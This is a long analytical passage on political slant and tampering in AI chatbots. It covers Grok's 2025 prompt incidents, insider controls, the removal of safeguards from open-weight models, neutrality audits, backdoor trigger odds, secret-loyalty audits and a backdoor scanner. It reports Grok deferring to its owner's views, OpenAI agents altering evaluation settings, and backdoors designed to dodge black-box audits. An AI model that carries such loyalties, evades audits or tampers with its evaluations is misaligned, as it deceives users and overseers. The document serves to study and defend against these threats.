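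Early on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus…* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an employee had broken company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the employee had got around xAI's review process. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

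On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update from the night before, rather than any individual, and said the update had restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that these told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

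That explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a few days earlier, xAI had deliberately added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI didn't list this line among the causes, and outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

The last case involved no known change to the prompt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports asking the newly released Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk and guessed that Grok looked up his views because it had information that he owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation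 on 15 July and added a line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, mentions a deployed model, probably Grok, that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. If it was Grok, this is a weak example of a secret loyalty, since users could see the searches and nobody has shown that xAI intended them. But it suggests that a model can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to.

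The table shows whether three safeguards would have caught each problem.

| Incident in 2025 | Signing the prompt | Review before release | Publishing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, protecting Musk and Trump | Yes, if the employee could not sign alone | Probably, since the employee had asked nobody | Yes, users found the line |
| May, South Africa | Yes, if the employee could not sign alone | Yes, if the employee had been unable to bypass it | Only if the public copy had matched the live prompt |
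| July, old instructions | Only if the software had checked the complete prompt | Possibly, if xAI had tested the complete prompt on real posts | No, the public copy lacked the text that xAI blamed |
| July, Musk's views | No, nobody had tampered with anything | Only by testing the answers | No, the prompt contained no such instruction |

Signing each piece of the prompt separately would not have helped with the July update if xAI had once approved the old instructions. The software would have needed to compare a hash of the full prompt that reached the model with the hash of an approved version. Parts that vary between conversations, such as the date, would have to be left out of the hash.

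xAI was already publishing its prompts when the old instructions came back. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in the published history. Employees updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested making it update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Anthropic also publishes past system prompts for Claude, and Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned them into a record that shows what changed between versions. Readers still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

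Even an accurate copy of the prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes an answer. The Decoder reports that in tests from April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training, but an ordinary model update might also explain the change. Readers can't tell from the published prompt which explanation is right.

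### Controlling who can change a model

Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence: securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and restricting what a possibly compromised model can do. Their infrastructure measures are the most relevant to tampering by employees and intruders.

- **Access control.** Only a few people can modify the datasets, and different teams work on different filters, so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline.
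- **Two-person approval.** No one can deploy a new model, alter a dataset or update a filter alone. Before a model goes live, somebody independent checks that it matches the approved version.
- **Tamper-proof logs.** These record who approved a model, how they tested it and how it is supposed to behave. Write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, can protect such records and the datasets themselves.
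- **Insider programmes.** Companies usually combine background checks with monitoring for unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to strengthen theirs.
- **Planted tests.** The developer slips known bad samples into its own data. If the filters let them through, somebody may have sabotaged the filters.

If xAI's software had required two people to approve prompt changes, the employee who changed the prompt in May would have needed an accomplice or a flaw in the software. A log alone would have shown at once who made the change, but it wouldn't have stopped it.

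These controls are weakest against the people who run the company. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive who wanted the Karsel chatbot to blame saboteurs could get that instruction approved, signed and logged like any other. AI agents that work on a company's systems also need controls. OpenAI reported that its own agents had altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

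Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures also reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Dividing the filters among separate teams can make the filters worse, and it gives more power to the few people who know the whole pipeline. Keeping a full history of training takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the larger Olmo 3 model takes up about 64 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 updates would require 6.4 petabytes. The compressed fingerprints that Liu and Sharma use in *Training Witnesses* would take far less space, but nobody could restore the model from them.

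Because none of this guarantees that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend treating it as untrusted while it is in use. Operators can monitor it, limit it to narrow tasks and run it in an isolated environment. These measures should work better against an agent that tries to send out passwords, which software can block, than against a chatbot whose answers lean slightly towards one government. They suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. That would help if an attacker had compromised only one developer, but not if all the models had learned the same slant from the web.

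### Models that anyone can retrain

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of these controls. Anyone can download the files, switch off any separate filters and fine-tune the model to behave differently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also can't withdraw the weights once they are released. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, in the same way.

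Signing still helps people who want the original model, because a retrained copy won't match the original developer's signature. It doesn't stop anyone from offering the retrained copy under a new name. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether two sets of weights were trained independently, which could reveal where such a copy came from.

Changing an open model's politics is fairly easy, as Waight and colleagues showed by training Llama on scripted news. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such changes harder. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights to make them less effective. Researchers who propose these defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked them, even the best lasted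 only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many failed within dozens. The gap between these results may be smaller than it looks, because a step usually covers a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples.

These defences may fail when an attacker uses different data or makes larger adjustments at each step, partly because developers train them against only a few kinds of attack. Models that do resist repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think enough fine-tuning can remove any safeguard, so developers can at most make removal burdensome.

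Leaving dangerous subjects out of pretraining has held up better, in some tests for thousands of training steps, but mainly when the subjects are whole fields of technical knowledge. It has done less to prevent general tendencies such as toxicity. A political slant is probably closer to a tendency than to a field of knowledge, and someone retraining a model that had never read about Karsel could still teach it to blame saboteurs.

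## How neutrality audits work and why their results differ

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a model since its developer signed it, but not whether the model takes sides. To check this, testers ask chatbots political questions and score the answers. Between late 2025 and late 2026, different audits rated Grok as even-handed, left-leaning or right-leaning. Their reported failure rates for chatbots ranged from under 0.01 per cent of answers to 90 per cent. Most of these results can be true at once, because the testers measured different things.

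### One question under five methods

Researchers have asked many models whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. A chatbot might argue for abolition when asked this, but write an equally good speech for either side on request.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests, much like the matched prompts that the Department of Energy wants its contractors to use. The tester might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and, in a separate conversation, one in favour of keeping it. Another AI model compares the two essays for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The full test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

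OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead varies the slant of the question. About 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the death penalty, the two extremes might be "Why does our government still murder prisoners?" and "Why do taxpayers feed killers for life?" An OpenAI model grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

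- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- amplifying the user's political stance,
- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side when there are several legitimate ones, and
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 questions to 24 models and had members of the public compare the anonymised answers head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, or about 18 each. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives the example of the death penalty, on which raters saw an answer from the Chinese model Qwen as quite left-slanted, one from Google's Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

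For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post reused the Stanford and Dartmouth questions but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

The fifth method gives models ordinary writing tasks instead of asking them for a verdict. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used tasks such as writing a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel, on 60 issues concerning the United States and China. They ran every task in English and Chinese. An AI model then labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

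The imagined chatbot would do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

| Method | What the tester would request | Who scores it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An essay for each side | An AI model | Even-handed |
| OpenAI | Answers to five questions with different slants | An AI model | Biased, for stating its own opinion and giving one side |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | An answer to the plain question | Members of the public | Left-leaning |
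| Schaul | The same answer in 30 words | A reporter | Left-leaning |
| Lim and Röttger | Letters, reports and stories about the death penalty, in two languages | An AI model checked against people | Unknown, since nobody asks for a verdict |

### What the five audits found

The scores on Anthropic's test were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four very small.

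OpenAI scored its models from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o scored no worse than 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers unrelated to politics. In one week in 2026, about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If ChatGPT's share is similar, fewer than about 0.17 per cent of its political answers would show signs of bias, which is still very low.

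The public judged the models more harshly, with both Democrats and Republicans seeing nearly all of them as leaning left. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes the study's finding that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. OpenAI said it was trying to make its models neutral. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers replied that they were measuring how users see the models' default answers, not the companies' motives.

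In the Post's test, 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the other figures: 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 per cent. Arya's result is surprising because the same chatbot rated Republicans far above Democrats in the Brookings quizzes.

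Lim and Röttger found that the language of the request mattered slightly more than whether the developer was American or Chinese. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote about issues concerning China, 10.9 per cent of its English texts were entirely positive, compared with 30.2 per cent of its Chinese ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the shares were 6.0 and 22.1 per cent. Waight and colleagues also found a gap between languages, using different questions.

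### Three verdicts on Grok

In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok recommended the Republican 92 per cent of the time and GPT the Democrat 97 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

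These percentages leave out refusals. The journalist 林 (2026) gives the full counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, for 1,437 answers each. Grok chose a Republican in 952 of them, or 66 per cent, and refused in 375. GPT chose a Democrat in 1,082, or 75 per cent, and refused in 313. The two models still differ greatly. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so they weren't simply predicting the winner.

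A Swedish study led by Chalmers University of Technology found a smaller difference. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, according to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

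*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and graded each pair of responses using Anthropic's grading instructions. Grok 4 Fast scored 89.9 per cent, above GPT-5.4 mini (83.7) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (81.2) but below Gemini 3 Flash (99.6).

| Audit | Version of Grok | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | Help both sides | 96% even-handed |
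| Amayuelas and colleagues, November 2026 | Grok 4 Fast | Argue both sides in 16 languages | 89.9% even-handed |
| Free Systems, late summer 2025 | Not stated | Answer contested questions | The most left-leaning major model, according to the public |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | 40% left only, but more right-leaning answers than any other model |
| Chalmers University of Technology, October 2026 | Not stated | Write about Swedish issues | Far from the other models on migration, crime and gender |
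| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate | Republican in 92% of its choices between the two main parties |

Grok could have produced all these results without changing, because a model that writes good essays for either side can still favour one side when it has to choose, and can lean left on taxes but right on gender. But Grok did change between these tests, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from the test methods.

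The Stanford and Dartmouth study offers a better comparison because its method stayed broadly the same. In the results published in May 2025, the public saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. By late summer, after the researchers had tested newer models, the public saw Grok as the most slanted. New versions can therefore change the ranking within months.

### Wording, length and search

Even small changes in wording can affect the result. The Political Compass is an online questionnaire that places people on left-right and authoritarian-libertarian scales. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight small open models in 300 ways. Most models scored as left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted significantly with the instructions, the language and the answer format.

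Amayuelas and colleagues found something similar with longer texts. They asked models for neutral passages and measured where each fell between the same model's arguments for and against. They found that 88 per cent of the variation was between passages the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. This variation barely fell when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so they attribute it mainly to the wording of the requests. A tester who asks a model about the death penalty only once therefore learns little about its general position.

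Convovo's wording was unusual because it forbade the balanced answer that most developers aim for. People rarely make such requests. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding on obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A forced choice therefore represents everyday use poorly, but it is a reasonable model of a voter facing a ballot full of unfamiliar names.

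The Post's 30-word limit also makes balance harder. These two invented answers to the death penalty question both fit:

- "The United States should abolish the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people, it costs more than life imprisonment, and there is little proof that it prevents murders."
- "Supporters say execution is just punishment for the worst murders. Opponents say courts make irreversible mistakes and apply it unequally."

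The first counts as left-leaning and the second as balanced. With 300 words, the first model might have given the other side too. Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more room for context when it discusses politics. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini nearly always included both sides within it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall allowed longer answers and still found that nearly all models seemed to lean left.

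OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the Post's findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since Schaul asked every question five times and the overall shares stayed fairly stable. The companies may have tested their products with different settings. The Post used the developer interface with a system prompt that covered only length and style, while a consumer chatbot usually has much longer instructions.

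System prompts can noticeably affect an audit's results. When Westwood and his colleagues told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Its ranking therefore mixes products with bare models, as the company partly acknowledges.

Web search also influences a model's answers. In Convovo's main test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the social network X in 41 per cent. Convovo then turned search off and tested both the original question and a version that added the candidates' names and parties. With the names added, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. That result alone doesn't show whether the lack of search or the added names led to the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps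 also refused the original question. OpenAI left web search out of its own bias test, so its low scores don't measure slant that comes from search results.

### Where testers put the centre

A tester has to decide where the centre is before calling an answer left-leaning. The Post used the American left and right, so an argument against the death penalty counted as left-leaning. Schaul notes that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. The same argument would hardly seem partisan in the European Union, whose charter bans the death penalty.

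Chalmers used the positions of Swedish parties as its reference. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions and compared the results with how the parties had voted. This shows where a model stands among real politicians, but the political centre moves after every election. It also differs between countries, so a model near the middle in Sweden could be well to the left in the United States.

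Asking the public to judge slant avoids the need to define a fixed political centre, but the results depend on who is asked. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same answers. All three groups of voters rated unslanted answers higher in quality, which suggests that they agree on more than their ratings of individual models imply. But people can perceive an accurate statement as slanted if it helps the other side.

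Anthropic's method compares how a model treats one political side with how it treats the other, so it doesn't require a definition of the political centre. That makes it useful across countries, but it can't detect a model that helps everyone equally yet always recommends the same policy when someone asks for advice.

Giving both sides is not always an improvement. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test that offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

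### Refusals and pass marks

Testers also disagree about how to treat refusals. Under Anthropic's grading instructions, which Amayuelas and colleagues reproduce, a model counts as consistent if it helps both sides or declines both. A chatbot that refused every political request would therefore score 100 per cent for even-handedness. Anthropic reports refusals separately, and found rates of 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 9 per cent for Llama 4.

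A model's bias score can depend heavily on how often it refuses to answer for one side only. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changed only the countries. In the Karsel case, a tester would ask who was liable for the flood, then swap the two governments and ask again. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models. Their bias scores fell substantially when the researchers left out these pairs. A tester would leave them out to measure how a model analyses a dispute, but include them to measure how it treats the people asking.

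The highest failure rate comes from the audit with the strictest pass mark. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error. An answer could apparently fail for a weak source without favouring anybody, so the 90 per cent is not a measure of political bias.

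### Should models grade models?

Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, which he compares to letting students grade their own exams. He argues that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares, and that people are unlikely to trust a company that evaluates itself. His team also found that models' grades often differ from the public's.

Anthropic replies that the choice of grader made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic has also published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. Its grader ranked two competitors above Claude, which is some evidence against crude favouritism.

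The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them. Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested the choice of grader more directly and found a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 per cent of the same 2,419 pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 per cent even-handed. That gap is wider than the one between first-placed Gemini and fifth-placed GPT-5 on Anthropic's test. The researchers read 12 of the pairs that only Gemini had rated unequal and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model being tested had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. GPT passed these pairs because both replies contained substantial text.

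Anthropic's check had found the same weakness in an OpenAI grader. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one said only that the issue was complex. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its score of 66 per cent probably depends more on the grader than the other models' scores do.

Some models favour their own answers more than others do. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did, while Gemini and GPT rated theirs within half a point of the other judges' scores. Companies can avoid this problem by using another developer's model to do the judging, but that doesn't help if all the models learned the same slant from the web. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles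 as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content.

Models are much better at narrower judgments. Lim and Röttger had people label 500 texts for or against an issue, tried six models on them and chose the most accurate. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that gives all six labels equal weight. In the Post's test, an OpenAI model's categories matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases. It is therefore reasonable to use a model to decide whether an essay argues against the death penalty, if people have checked a sample. Whether the essay is unfair is harder to judge, and people from different parties should have a say.

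### Scores for newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in Anthropic's 2025 comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. In October it reported 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from an automated news site. The site found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the new scores on the Anthropic pages it checked. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

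The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, with judges from outside Anthropic. They passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with the 99 per cent figure, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it, because a model that was even-handed on only 95 per cent of such pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in six. In repeated trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one email request 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it comes from a single email request.

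A score of 99 per cent leaves almost no room to show improvement or to distinguish between good models. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so its models may improve more on this test than on tests that ask for a verdict. In the Post's test, Claude Opus 4.8 still gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers. Nobody has published a similar test of the 5.5 models to show whether this has changed.

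### What an average hides

Anthropic's original test has nine pairs on each of its 150 topics. A model that failed every pair on the death penalty and passed all the others would score 99.3 per cent. A slant on the Karsel dam disaster wouldn't affect the score unless somebody had added the disaster to the list of topics.

Real models are less even-handed on some topics than on others. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 85.5 per cent of all pairs were even-handed, but the rates for gender, immigration and climate change were between 60 and 75 per cent. All 11 models did worse on these three topics, usually by giving more help to the side in favour of the policy. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 leaned left more often overall but gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, which an average would have hidden. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because the answer matched Elon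 Musk's public position, but the match alone doesn't prove it.

Combining results across languages can make opposite slants cancel out. In Lim and Röttger's results for GPT-4o-mini on issues concerning China, 11 per cent of the English texts were positive and 33 per cent negative, while 31 per cent of the Chinese texts were positive and 18 per cent negative. The averages, 21 per cent positive and 26 per cent negative, look close to balanced, although readers of either language alone would have seen a slant.

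An average also can't reveal a backdoor unless a test question contains its trigger. Adding questions without the trigger would make the score more precise but still wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

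## Looking for hidden manipulation in a finished model

Suppose a backdoor makes the Karsel chatbot blame saboteurs only when a certain cue appears, and that cue occurs in one prompt in a million. The chance that testers who don't know the cue will meet it at least once in *n* random prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If the cue for a backdoor appears in one prompt in a million, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it. They would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance. But a chatbot that answered 100 million prompts a day would receive the cue about 100 times a day, so a backdoor can be too rare for testers to find and still reach many users.

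An attacker can make testers far less likely to find a backdoor by choosing a cue that nobody would type by accident. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two cues at once, one of which is unlikely to come up in a developer's own tests. Testers who do hit the cue still have to notice the result. Gibberish stands out, but a single reply blaming saboteurs among 10,000 others looks like the ordinary randomness in a model's choice of words.

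Auditors can improve these odds if they have some idea what to look for, or if they can examine the weights or the training data.

### Questioning a model about its loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much prior knowledge helps. They gave three open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, a hidden loyalty to one politician. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit this politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

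The researchers then ran five fixed black-box tests. In one, they asked the model about its loyalties. In others, they had it continue a half-written answer or write both sides of a conversation. They ran each test 30 times per model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
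| The conditions that set off this loyalty, but not whom it served | 0% |
| Whom it served, but not the conditions | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and the test |

Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones at any of these levels. When the researchers told Petri the politician and the conditions, the behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest model seemed loyal in 70 per cent of conversations before anyone had given it a loyalty, because extreme prompts can produce extreme answers. Auditors therefore need to compare a suspect model with a clean one, or repeat the test with other politicians' names.

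Lamerton and Roger describe detection as low even when auditors know the politician. But auditors can repeat a test, so knowing the politician is more useful than it looks from the percentages. If one reply in ten reveals a loyalty, 30 replies will include at least one such reply 96 per cent of the time. The untouched models produced none in the fixed tests. Each of the three loyal models revealed its loyalty in at least three of 30 replies to direct questions, but three other models, trained on data with a smaller share of loyal examples, gave at most one revealing reply in 30 on any test.

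Auditors who don't know the principal, the person or organisation that a model secretly serves, can test a list of candidates. Banerjee (2026) estimates in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as leaders of hostile states and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The auditors also have to guess the conditions under which the model acts on its loyalty. At 20 conversations for each combination of principal and condition, testing 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations for 25 principals and 4 million for 2,000. A large developer could probably afford to test the shorter list, but the search would fail if the right conditions weren't among those tested.

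It takes less work to swap names in ordinary business scenarios and compare the model's answers. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, written by a participant in a July 2026 hackathon, reports that a test model denied having any loyalty but recommended gentler treatment for one company than for another in otherwise identical cases. This is weak evidence because the project tested a single model over a weekend, but the method is close to the paired prompts that testers already use to measure even-handedness.

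### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Auditors who have the model's files can search for a trigger without guessing at it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for this purpose. It relies on several signatures of a backdoored model:

- **Leaked examples.** The model memorises the poisoned examples unusually well and can reproduce them, trigger included.
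- **Odd attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The tokens of a trigger mostly influence one another and have little direct influence on the rest of the prompt.
- **Predictable output.** The trigger narrows the range of things the model is likely to write.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model tested, any one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time on average.

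*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words substituted for the trigger could also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings, so that some of the outputs may contain memorised poisoned examples.
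2. It picks out fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

Leaving out some minor corrections, the score for a fragment *x* is the average over the questions of

γA + δH + ζD

where A is the attention that the question's tokens give to the fragment, H is the uncertainty of the model's output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the fragment is there. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and large when many tokens are plausible. A real trigger should lower all three parts, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

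Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of the 6 that responded by writing insecure code. In one of those six, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger among the leaked fragments or ranked it too low. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

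These results are good but narrow, because the 47 models contained only two kinds of backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

The search for triggers doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but the final check partly does. The researchers wrote one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a trigger that made a chatbot slightly kinder to the upstream government would require a third measure. The researchers also planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether a large model would as readily reproduce a few hundred documents scattered through its pretraining data.

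Microsoft lists further limits in its public account of the work. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a company's servers, it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a single score:

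score = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

The *h* values are the activations at the end of the prompt, and the *u* values are fixed numbers that researchers choose so that a high score indicates the behaviour they are looking for.

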